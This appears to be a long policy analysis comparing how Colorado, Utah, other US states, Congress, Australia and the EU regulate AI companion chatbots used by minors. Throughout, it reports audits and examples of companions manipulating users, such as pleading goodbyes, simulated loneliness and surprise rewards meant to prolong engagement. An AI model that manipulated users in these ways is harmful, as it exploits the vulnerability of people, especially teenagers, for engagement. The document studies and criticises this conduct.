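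One word in Rule 11.4 needs correcting. The Act covers chatbots that *simulate* emotional dependence, for example by pretending to need the user. The draft repeats this, but its monitoring factor refers to responses that *stimulate* emotional dependence, which would mean making the user need the chatbot. This is probably a typo, but the two words would lead an operator to monitor different things, since a chatbot can make users depend on it without claiming to need them.

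### What the missing factor changes

Rule 11.4's open-ended list has no equivalent of the industry factor in Rule 11.3. The Act's use of "feasible" may explain the difference, since judging what is feasible naturally involves looking at what others have managed to do.

The omission probably hurts operators more than it hurts the state, since an operator would like to present the manipulative replies in the Harvard audit as normal. But the state also loses the chance to cite Flourish, the one app in the audit with no such replies, which would be the obvious example under a factor like the one for sexual content. Weiser's office could add the same kind of one-way factor to Rule 11.4, so that an operator could be faulted for lacking a competitor's better safeguard but not excused by a competitor's bad behaviour.

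### Why age checks have a standard and goodbyes don't

The draft is much readier to use outside benchmarks on other subjects.

| Subject | Test in the Act | Outside benchmark in the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Age of users | "Commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods | ISO/IEC 27566; "industry standard" accuracy rates |
| Measuring suicidal thoughts | "Evidence-based" methods | Clinical tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale |
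| Sexual content | "Technically feasible measures" | Comparable safeguards elsewhere in the industry |
| Simulated emotional dependence | "Reasonable measures" | None named |

Rule 14.2 incorporates the 2025 text of the first part of the ISO standard into the regulation. A method that follows the standard must still meet all nine of the department's conditions, so the rule is not a safe harbour, which would protect a company for following a named standard. For instance, an operator's check could satisfy the standard but still fall short because it offered users no alternative to showing a government ID, or because it never revised its age estimate after a girl began to discuss her eighth-grade homework.

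The draft doesn't give a figure for the "industry standard" accuracy rate, so if every operator's age prediction were poor, a poor rate would be standard. But the same condition also requires a method to be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors, which gives the department grounds to object even if the whole industry does badly.

Under the draft, an operator also can't treat an inconclusive result as grounds for concluding that a user is an adult. This clause would have mattered for the new ChatGPT accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested, which had little history for OpenAI's age model to use. If a user states outright that she is a minor, ignoring her counts towards a finding that the operator wilfully disregarded the evidence.

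The department doesn't explain why it names no comparable standard for manipulation. The most likely reason is that an age check can be scored against people's real ages. A laboratory can recruit a thousand people with birth certificates and count how many 15-year-olds the check passes as adults, and another laboratory can repeat the test and compare the numbers. A tester of manipulation first has to decide which replies count as manipulative. The benchmark studies found that AI judges disagree about that, and the people who write the rules disagree about whether a teasing remark is a fault.

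Age checks are also easier to separate from the rest of the product. Character.AI sends users to an outside company, Persona, to prove that they are adults, and such a supplier has good reason to want a certificate to show customers. No outside company can supply a companion's goodbyes separately, because the model, the character's persona and its memory produce them together.

The clinical tools in the table don't fill the gap because they measure a person's state of mind, as do the questionnaires that Fang and colleagues used to measure emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A questionnaire can show that a girl has come to depend on her companion after a month, but not whether one of the companion's messages simulated dependence on her, which the Act requires operators to guard against.

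A standard is still possible, and the six behaviours already give a rough outline of one. A standards body would have to write test scripts for each behaviour, agree on how to grade the replies, and set a maximum failure rate that a careful operator could meet.

### What operators would have to count

The annual report could help produce a benchmark, but it would contain the wrong figures for judging safeguards against manipulative engagement. Rule 13 would require each operator to report how many users it first took for adults and later found to be minors, how many reports and detections there were of sexually explicit content reaching minors, and how long it took to resolve the reports. After a few years, the attorney general could compare companies and roughly estimate a normal error rate.

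For emotional dependence, the draft requires only "a general description" of the operator's methods, including how they deal with risks that build up over time. It doesn't require operators to count pleading replies, failed tests or complaints, though the Act's phrase "any additional metrics" seems broad enough to support such a requirement. Without these counts, the department won't learn how often the safeguards fail.

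(The reporting rule also has a calendar problem. The first report is due by July 1, 2027, and is supposed to cover the whole of 2027.)

The draft leaves less room for dispute where it specifies a setting. Rule 11.5 would turn off a companion's memory of past conversations with a minor by default. The companion then couldn't bring up a girl's earlier quarrel with her sister to keep her talking at bedtime. California has a similar default for children that only a parent can change, while Colorado's draft would let minors change it themselves.

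### Flexible, objective, or both

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) began in June with a list of questions. It asked for comments on costs and for relevant research, and stressed that the questions didn't commit the attorney general to any position. Three of the replies came on July 13, before the August draft, so they are requests rather than criticisms of its wording.

In its letter, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked for clearer exemptions and definitions, and for flexibility in how operators estimate age. The August draft partly met both requests. Rule 8 spells out several exemptions, and Rule 9.2 accepts various ways of estimating age, including cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a user is a minor.

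In a joint letter (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay welcomed the department's use of its rulemaking power. EPIC's summary of the letter (2026) argued that strong rules could close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". That is a lot to expect of rules, because the department can explain what it regards as reasonable but can't turn a duty to take reasonable measures into a ban on bad messages like the one Hawaii's legislature chose.

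NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for "flexible compliance standards, objective chatbot safety criteria, and practical age-estimation methods". The first two are in tension. An objective criterion might be a maximum failure rate on a published set of simulated goodbyes, and a company that exceeded it would fail however sensible its approach. The department chose flexibility for emotional dependence in Rule 11.4, so NetChoice's members still have no numerical target.

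The parents whose complaints Wilson reported in October want a stronger law rather than better rules, and the organisation Blue Rising is asking legislators to strengthen the Act next year. Some parents had also objected to the words "technically feasible". Rule 11.3 partly addresses that objection, because an operator that can't find a workable safeguard would have to consider not offering the chatbot. Rule 11.4 has no requirement as strict as that.

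### The October redraft and the January deadline

The department promised a revised draft by September 23 for anyone who commented by September 4, but the revision is dated October 6. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, credits it with "a number of constructive revisions", including new ways for a company to show that software didn't drive a decision. Those changes concern automated decisions rather than companions. The revision also renumbered some rules, moving human review from Rule 7.7 to Rule 8.7. The wording and number of Rule 11.4 may therefore have changed since the August draft.

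Businesses asked for more time, but the department kept the starting date and said in a cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind anyone later and that the letter doesn't define "egregious" or "intentional." He has a point, especially since Weiser was the Democratic candidate for governor in November and a successor will do most of the enforcing.

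The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also wants companies to get notice and a chance to fix violations, and wants "knowing" and "repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected failures. These changes would protect the operator of a companion chatbot that produced one stray plea. That protection would be reasonable if the operator had been testing all along, but much less so if it learned about the plea only because a parent complained.

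The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for October 26. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes at the hearing, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC counsel Kara Williams, by contrast, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers, the companies that use automated decision software, keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

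No final rules had been reported by early December, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before the deadline. The Act's duties start on January 1 regardless. If an operator waits for the final wording before it starts testing how its companion responds when a simulated teenage user says goodbye, it will have no test results to show by that date.

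## Who is writing the rules in the United States?

Technology companies supported the bill that became Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, and safety advocates opposed it, while the legislature was still debating it in March 2026. The attorney general is now writing rules for the act. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups all try to shape state legislation, and their wording can determine which products a law covers before anyone considers whether a safeguard is reasonable. Several professional and technical bodies could also write a standard on manipulative engagement, but none has yet produced one that binds an operator.

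### Six bills that resembled Oregon's

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March, compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Each bill was structured much like Oregon's SB 1546, but with changes that could protect companies.

All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could have left out products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them. (Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* notes that Oregon lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation.) Finally, the bills narrowed when an operator has to treat someone as a child. Arizona's extra duties applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a 15-year-old who used a chatbot without registering might have had no protection.

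Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments" and then use other groups to simulate local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google works with legislators one provision at a time and is "consistent on what they want to see".

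This is good evidence that Google backed several of the bills and tried to edit at least one, but it doesn't establish who wrote the first draft. Similar wording is weak evidence of authorship because legislators often copy from each other. For example, Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques closely follows Washington's.

The trade group also objected to one of the provisions that critics consider too favorable to industry. Hawaii's bill applied if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Advocates said this would let companies ignore users who were probably children. Bagchi feared it would push companies to verify ages or collect more data about everyone. Both worries are plausible, since companies might check users' ages more or avoid learning them, depending on how cautious they are.

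Four of the six bills became law, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho. Nebraska passed chatbot rules in a different bill, LB 525, and Arizona was not among the twelve states with companion laws in September. Hawaii's final law bans outputs that discourage a minor from leaving, one of the strictest rules in the country. Google supported the bill in March, while the House was still considering it, so the company may not have wanted this clause. A company's backing is therefore a poor guide to how strict the finished law will be.

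### An exemption that depends on the surrounding app

The exemption for embedded chatbots also appears in a U.S. House bill, the *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), which Representative Miller-Meeks drafted in June. The bill excludes "a feature within another software application" that "does not have the primary purpose of simulating human conversation".

Suppose a 15-year-old talks every night to a companion character inside a photo-sharing app. Grammatically, the phrase about primary purpose can describe either the app or the companion feature. The character is exempt if the phrase describes the app, which exists for sharing photos, but covered if it describes the feature. The same character in its own app would be covered under either reading.

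Some exemption of this kind makes sense, since a bank's customer service chatbot isn't a companion. But whether a chatbot is exempt should depend on what it does. Colorado's final Act is better in this respect because two of its exemptions depend partly on whether the service is designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction.

### What the advocates wrote

Advocates have published their own model bills. The best known is the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*.

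The bill treats chatbots as products and covers users of every age. A provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused, even if the provider had "exercised all reasonable care". An operator that had met every industry standard could still be held liable, so the argument over what counts as reasonable would matter much less in an injury case.

Even before anyone was hurt, the attorney general would have to define risks and the metrics for measuring them, and every provider would have to test its chatbot against those metrics each month. One metric could be the share of simulated goodbyes that get a manipulative reply. Providers would also have to publish monthly whatever safety information the attorney general specified.

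In the bill, Winters and colleagues try to limit manipulative techniques by restricting data rather than by listing the techniques. A provider couldn't classify a user's personality or behaviour beyond what her request required, and it generally couldn't use personal data from outside the chat. Users could sue for $5,000 for each violation of the privacy rules. These data limits would make it harder to work out which plea a particular user finds hardest to resist, but a companion could still send everyone the same one. If a user lost only half an hour of sleep because of the plea, she would struggle to prove an injury, and any consequence for the operator would depend on the attorney general's metrics.

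Public Citizen's *Model State Law* is much shorter and protects only minors. It would require operators to prevent minors from using chatbots that simulate feelings or relationships, or that nudge them to come back for companionship. A minor or parent could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for actual damages if those were higher. A note to legislators recommends that companies wind down children's existing access slowly, because abrupt changes to chatbots have triggered crises in users who depended on them. Character.AI similarly cut minors' chat time week by week before ending it.

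Advocates' wording also gets into bills. In March, a draft of Utah's HB 438 defined "affirmative consent" in almost the same words as the People-First bill. It also kept the phrase "chatbot provider", although the Utah bill called such companies operators and didn't define a provider. Winters and colleagues say they reused existing legislative language, so the two texts could share an older source. But the leftover phrase suggests that somebody in Utah copied from the model bill or a closely related text.

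### Surprise badges and evening reminders

The two sides approach engagement very differently. Hawaii's law, which Google supported as a bill, bars points and similar rewards given unpredictably to increase engagement. Colorado's Act and the federal bill have essentially the same clause. Public Citizen's closest equivalent is its ban on companionship nudging, meaning prompts to return for emotional support or companionship.

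An app might send a 15-year-old a surprise badge for coming back and a notification reading "I'm here if you want to talk". The rewards clause covers only the badge, and only if the state can prove what the operator intended. The nudging clause covers the notification whatever the operator intended, but it covers the badge only if the badge also invites her back for support.

An operator whose chatbot has never awarded points could comply with the rewards clause without changing anything. The nudging clause would be a much greater burden because it restricts messages that bring users back. It could also block a reminder that a teenager had asked for. Neither clause covers a chatbot that responds to "goodnight" by saying it is lonely, but Public Citizen's ban on simulated feelings does, as does Hawaii's separate rule on users leaving a conversation.

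A legislator who wanted to cover both badges and notifications would have to borrow from both sides. The first draft of Utah's HB 438 had a reasonable compromise on notifications. It would have barred messages encouraging further engagement "without the affirmative consent" of the user, so a teenager could ask for a reminder, but the app couldn't send one by default.

### Utah's safe harbour

Utah came closest to creating a safe harbour, which would have protected companies that followed an official standard. A safe harbour gives companies certainty and gives the state safeguards that it might struggle to impose one lawsuit at a time. But a weak or outdated standard could protect companies from claims they deserve to lose.

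Utah already had a similar rule for mental-health chatbots. HB 452 gives a company a defence if it creates a detailed safeguard policy, MLex reported. The company writes that policy itself, whereas a later draft of HB 438 would have had the state write the standard.

The first version of Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 438, dated January 30, relied heavily on industry standards. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required "commercially reasonable" protocols for situations such as suicidal thoughts or psychological dependency. From May 2027, companies would have had to either give researchers access or hire an independent assessor, who would have applied "generally accepted industry standards" at least as rigorous as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

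This draft also required companies to publish, at least quarterly, median hours of use and the hours of their heaviest users, with separate figures for minors and adults. Those figures would have been useful because researchers know little about people who spend every evening with a companion.

Its safe harbour was for chatbots that weren't companions. A company would have qualified if it didn't market or design its chatbot as a friend and built it to refuse a sustained personal relationship. The chatbot also couldn't express affection, "emotional need, or longing" unprompted. A general assistant could have qualified by behaving like an assistant. (The draft had a serious flaw elsewhere. If a chatbot displayed a notice throughout the conversation that it was AI, the state couldn't take action over banned notifications, or even over material harmful to minors. This was probably a wrong section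 number.)

The Utah Legislature's second substitute, of March 2, extended the idea to companions themselves. It would have let the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set standards for limiting "a user's emotional and social attachment" and for design features that stop a companion from returning a user's attempts to form a relationship. An operator that met those standards would not have been liable for any violation of the act, but it would have had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding test, that it qualified.

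The substitute had no direct rule against pleading with users or rewarding them unpredictably. The safe harbour was the only part that dealt with attachment, so companies would have limited attachment in exchange for protection from other claims, such as failing to label an advertisement. The office didn't have to write any standards, and companies could not have used the safe harbour until it did.

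A separate safe harbour for age checks was badly worded. An operator that used an approved method would not have been liable for violating the rules on minors. Taken literally, this would have let an operator correctly identify a user as 15 and then ignore the rules protecting her. The drafters presumably meant to protect operators that used an approved method but still mistook a child for an adult.

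The Utah Legislature's fourth substitute bill, dated March 5, had the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity write the standards and the attorney general bring the cases. An economic development agency has reasons to keep companies happy, so it seems a worse choice than an office with AI expertise. A fifth version kept the safe harbour for age checks but replaced the broader standards with a study due in late 2026, according to an AI-generated summary on the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker.

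The House passed the companion bill 68 to 1 in February, but the Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on March 5. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes the result as three votes short. In a letter, the White House had called another of Fiefia's bills, HB 286 on safety plans from AI developers, "unfixable". Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that the House speaker said after the letter that the companion bill would "for sure" go ahead. It therefore isn't clear that federal pressure caused the companion bill's defeat.

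Fiefia will be in a better position to try again. He ousted a state senator and is moving to the chamber that rejected his bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Bodies that could write a standard

BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, has the most developed plan. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*, run by its charitable foundation, aims to bring AI companies together with consumer brands, mental health professionals and advocacy groups. Engle, Atleson and Evans (2026), in *AI Companion Tech Governance*, presented a two-phase proposal in May:

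1. Participants agree on safeguards for chatbots used by children and teenagers, including "normative standards for chatbot behavior" and ways to measure how common each harm is.
2. BBB National Programs publishes the safeguards, persuades companies to adopt them, and sets up a third party to hold companies to them.

The second phase matters more for enforcement, because an operator that signed up would be making a specific promise that outsiders could check. But the initiative is still recruiting members. It currently offers a risk matrix on generative AI and children from its advertising review unit, with nonbinding best practices.

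The American Psychological Association (APA) could supply the clinical knowledge that most of the engagement rules lack. In the same May presentation, it recommended that legislators treat companions as a public health issue, and it called for safe default settings for minors and "no anthropomorphizing", meaning chatbots shouldn't be made to seem human. These are policy recommendations, and the last is closer to New York's ban on simulated friendship than to a test an operator could run. An operator would need something narrower from the APA, such as an agreed way to tell whether a reply to "goodnight" pressures a 15-year-old.

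The technical standards are more formal, but they mostly cover subjects other than manipulative engagement. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in general. An assessor could use it to check whether a company had identified emotional dependence as a risk and assigned someone to address it, but it sets no limit on manipulative goodbyes. The ISO standard in Colorado's draft rules covers only age checks. IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard on the ethics of systems that emulate empathy, is more relevant to companions, but it is also voluntary.

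### How much should companies decide?

The case for involving companies is strong. They have the conversation logs, they know how often their filters fail, and they can predict side effects that a legislator might miss. An engineer could have caught the mistake in New York's memory rule, which may stop a chatbot from remembering a child's peanut allergy. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* adds that legislation is slow and varies from state to state, while companies could agree on shared standards without having to "police themselves", because an outside body would hold them accountable.

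The risk is that companies use the same knowledge to write rules they already meet. Without lying, a company could give accurate advice about rewards, recommend a clause that covers only points, and never mention that its companion keeps users by pleading with them to stay. The Harvard audit found manipulative goodbyes in five of six apps, so an agreement among the companies that make such apps could easily treat some pleading as normal.

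Advocates make mistakes too, as the missing badge rule in Public Citizen's model shows, but they don't earn money from longer conversations.

Companies are well placed to advise on how to simulate a teenager saying goodbye, what a test costs, and how quickly they can fix a fault. But they have a direct financial interest in which products a law covers, what failure rate is acceptable, and who may sue, so legislators and regulators should decide those questions themselves. BBB National Programs' plan would be more credible if the participating child psychologists could block a draft that the companies liked. Its proposed participants include advertising technology firms, which may also profit when children stay online.

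Legislators could also publish the wording that lobbyists and advocates send them. This would have shown readers which sentences Google proposed for Hawaii's bill and where the term "chatbot provider" in Utah's bill came from.

### Four federal bills

Congress has several bills on chatbots and minors, and they would give the main decision to different people.

| Bill | Main rule on engagement with minors | Who would mostly decide |
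|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI Services Act | No unpredictable rewards intended to increase engagement | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | "Reasonable measures" against creating emotional dependency | FTC, state attorneys general and courts |
| CHATBOT Act | Parents can turn off notifications and rewards | Parents |
| GUARD Act, as amended | No AI companions for minors at all | Congress |

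Senators Husted and Kim's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (CHAT Act 2.0) would do the most to create a benchmark. It would have NIST study manipulation and emotional dependency, and the FTC publish "recommended best practices" every year for each type of companion. Those recommendations wouldn't bind anyone directly, but an operator that ignored them would find it harder to call its measures reasonable.

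The bill would ban companions made for friendship from keeping any memory of a minor's earlier conversations, and would require a pop-up at least every 90 minutes suggesting a break. Its clause on "creating emotional dependency" doesn't mention minors, although the phrases after it do, so it might protect adults as well, which would go further than the state laws on engagement. But the bill covers chatbots whose primary purpose is companionship or education, so it might not cover the general assistant that the student in the first section confides in.

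The Conversational AI Services Act is weaker on engagement. Like Oregon's law, it mentions simulated emotional dependence only as an example of statements that could make a chatbot seem human. The operator of a clearly labelled companion could therefore argue that the act doesn't cover the goodnight plea. The FTC would enforce the act, and users would get no new right to sue.

The CHATBOT Act would give parents more control. Protzmann explains that it would require family accounts for children under 13 and parental consent for teenagers. Parents could stop the surprise badge by turning off rewards, but she doesn't list a way to turn off pleading. KSL NewsRadio reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had passed the bill and sent it to the full Senate. As of early December, there were no reports that any of the four bills had become law.

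The GUARD Act would bar operators from offering AI companions to minors, which would largely avoid the argument over what measures are reasonable for them. The remaining disputes would be about which chatbots count as companions and how reliable the age checks are.

### What federal pre-emption would change

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling that replaces their rules. A ceiling would matter most for companions, because states have written nearly all the rules so far.

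If Congress passed the Conversational AI Services Act and amended it to bar stricter state rules, Hawaii could no longer enforce its ban on outputs that discourage a minor from leaving. Washington's and Connecticut's lists of manipulative techniques would no longer apply, and Colorado's attorney general would lose the power to ask whether an operator had tested its chatbot's goodbye messages. The national rule on engagement would mainly cover points awarded unpredictably, and the FTC would decide when to enforce it.

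The bill currently has no such clause, so stricter state rules would generally survive unless they conflicted with it. The CHAT Act 2.0 is less clear. It preserves state laws on the privacy and security of personal information if they are consistent with it but doesn't mention state laws on manipulation, so companies and attorneys general would probably argue in court about whether those laws survive.

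Congress has already considered a much broader block, a moratorium on state AI laws that threatened California's SB 243 in June 2025. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Steve Padilla, said he couldn't think of "a more irresponsible or stupid thing to do", according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). The moratorium failed, but by August OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported.

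Google sought federal limits on state AI laws in 2025 and supported several state chatbot bills in 2026. These positions are consistent if it wants a single set of rules that it can accept. Wanting uniform rules is reasonable, since an operator can't easily give its companion a different personality in each state. But uniform rules are objectionable if they leave out companions' pleas to users, notifications and chatbots inside larger apps.

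President Trump also issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an order can't repeal a state statute. The administration was supposed to follow the order with a list of "onerous" state laws to challenge, but in May the list was a month overdue, according to the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026). By then, states had passed more bills on chatbots and similar consumer-facing AI than on any other AI subject the podcast's speakers were following.

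If Congress doesn't set a ceiling, a large state may set the national standard. In Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Padilla argues that California is big enough for its standards to influence other states. An operator that has retrained its companion to stop discouraging Californian children from taking breaks would have to do extra work to keep the old behaviour for children in Arizona. Time limits are different, because an app can easily apply California's two-hour daily limit to some users and not others.

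## How do other countries set the standard?

An operator that sells its companion abroad has to follow rules made in different ways. Australia lets trade associations draft binding codes, subject to a regulator's approval. These codes cover companion chatbots but concern harmful content rather than manipulation. The European Union has a general ban on manipulative AI, but it requires significant harm. In autumn 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws that would deal more directly with emotional dependence and addictive design. In China, government bodies wrote the rules for human-like AI themselves and brought them into force within seven months of the first draft. The Chinese draft has the most direct rule on letting users leave.

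### How an industry draft becomes law in Australia

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives industry the first chance to write the rules. The latest round of codes covers material that is unsuitable for children. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), it went like this:

1. In July 2024 the Commissioner, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, sent notices to five industry associations asking for codes. Their members include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. She also published a paper setting out what she expected.
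2. The associations wrote drafts and consulted the public for a month.
3. They submitted the drafts in February and March 2025, after she granted them an extension.
4. She assessed whether the drafts provided "appropriate community safeguards". In April she told the associations that in her preliminary view they did not, and gave them until May 20 to submit revised codes.
5. She registered three codes in June and six in September, which made them enforceable. Most of the duties in the last six began on March 9, 2026.

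If an industry code isn't good enough, the Commissioner can write the rule herself, which Australian law calls an "industry standard". This is the phrase's regulator-imposed meaning, one of the four. It is almost the opposite of industry custom, because a standard exists only where the industry's own proposal has failed.

This has already happened in an earlier round of codes, which covered material such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The eSafety Commissioner (2023) refused to register two of the eight codes. She replaced them with standards that took effect on December 22, 2024, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. Work on the codes had begun in September 2021, so settling the rules for those two sections of the industry took more than three years.

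The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards* notes that Parliament can disallow a standard but doesn't review a code, so companies' drafts get less parliamentary scrutiny than a public official's. Another reason for companies to prefer a code is that, under the Act, they face a penalty for breaching it only if they ignore the Commissioner's direction to comply, whereas breaching a standard is punishable in itself.

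Australia's eSafety Commissioner can write the rule herself, which gives her a strong bargaining position, and she used it on companions. In *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn*, she complained that the early drafts did too little about companions that simulate sexualised interactions with children, and that they left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. In June 2025 she objected that the measures for companion features didn't cover companions inside messaging services and social media. Several American bills exempted such chatbots, but the Australian regulator could challenge the gap before she approved the text.

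### What the Australian codes require of companions

Generative AI services, including companion chatbots, must take "meaningful steps" to keep children from age-inappropriate content, according to *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The rules mainly cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, including in text conversations. Many services must assess the risk that children will encounter such content and adopt proportionate protections, such as age assurance, parental controls and a way to complain.

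The goodnight plea is none of these things, so an operator could comply with the codes and still send it. The gap comes from the Act rather than the associations' drafting. In the notices, the Commissioner could request codes only for certain classes of material, which Australia defines largely through its classification scheme for films and games. That scheme covers content such as violence and has no category for messages that make a 15-year-old feel guilty about going to bed.

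The codes show that a regulator can get companies to write detailed rules for AI companions, but adding a clause on farewells would probably require an amendment to the Act or a different law.

The regulator's best-known action on companions also focused on content. On October 23, 2025, it sent legal notices to Character.ai, Nomi, Chai and Chub.ai, according to Board Stewardship's *Australia Issues Legal Notices To AI Firms Under Online Safety Act*. The companies had to explain how they keep children away from explicit and self-harm material or risk fines of up to A$825,000 a day. The notices only demanded information and came before most of the companion duties began, so they aren't evidence of how strictly the regulator will enforce the codes.

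### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, explained that the EU had no legal framework specific to companions in May 2026, but that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may still apply. The AI Act comes closest to a rule on manipulative engagement, because Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, whether their users are adults or children.

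The ban applies to a companion only if it meets three conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm.

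The goodnight plea could well count as manipulative, and if the girl stays up because of it, it has changed her decision. But the case would usually fail because there is too little harm. In the Harvard experiment, a plea like this one kept adults less than half a minute longer than a neutral farewell did. An authority would have a much stronger case if a companion had pleaded every night for a year with a teenager who stopped sleeping and began to hurt herself, but the safeguard would then come too late to protect her.

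The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what Article 5 means, but they help a regulator by treating harm as something that can build up over time and by accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended. An operator therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody wrote the plea. One example in the guidelines is a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to make the child play compulsively. The same reasoning would apply to a companion that handed out surprise badges in this way, provided significant harm was likely.

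*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble". That is fair for ordinary companion use, since most of what companions do to keep people talking falls short of significant harm. It is a less fair description of the maximum penalty, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

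### What harmonised standards can settle

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption is the nearest EU equivalent to the safe harbour that Utah considered, though an authority can still try to show that a product breaks the law.

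Under the AI Act, the presumption applies to the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on providers of general-purpose models, but not to the Article 5 ban. An authority could therefore find that a companion manipulates people illegally even if its operator followed every harmonised standard on risk management and record-keeping.

A standard for testing how AI companions handle farewells could still supply useful evidence. But whether a certain rate of guilt-inducing replies is likely to cause significant harm is a legal question, which engineers can't settle by agreeing on a threshold.

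### Why Italy fined Replika's maker

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the best-known European action against an AI companion. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, the American company Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The Garante imposed the fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it claimed to exclude minors but had no effective way to check ages. At the time of the 2023 order, Luka had no age check. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

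None of these grounds concerns manipulative engagement. Luka could fix every fault behind the fine without changing how Replika responds to a goodbye. The case is still a useful precedent because companions depend on intimate personal data, and privacy regulators already have the power to stop companies from processing it. The Garante stopped the processing within days of raising its concerns about children, but took more than two years to decide on a fine.

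### Two proposals on dependence and addictive design

On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). Most of the attention went to its limits on social media accounts for children under 15, which the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* emphasises, but Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

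The text is narrower than her remark. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Friendly chat would remain legal. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring. By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where the minor's safety requires it. That exception would let a chatbot remember a child's suicidal remarks from the night before, and probably a peanut allergy, which New York's memory rule may not allow.

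The test in Colorado's Act is whether a chatbot simulates dependence, whereas under Article 14 it would be whether the chatbot's design is likely to make the user dependent. The Commission's test is closer to what worries parents, but it is harder to apply, because a transcript of a companion claiming to be lonely can't show whether a girl will come to rely on it over six months. As the trials in adults showed, researchers can't yet say which designs cause dependence. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, the source of much of the agreeable, human-like behaviour.

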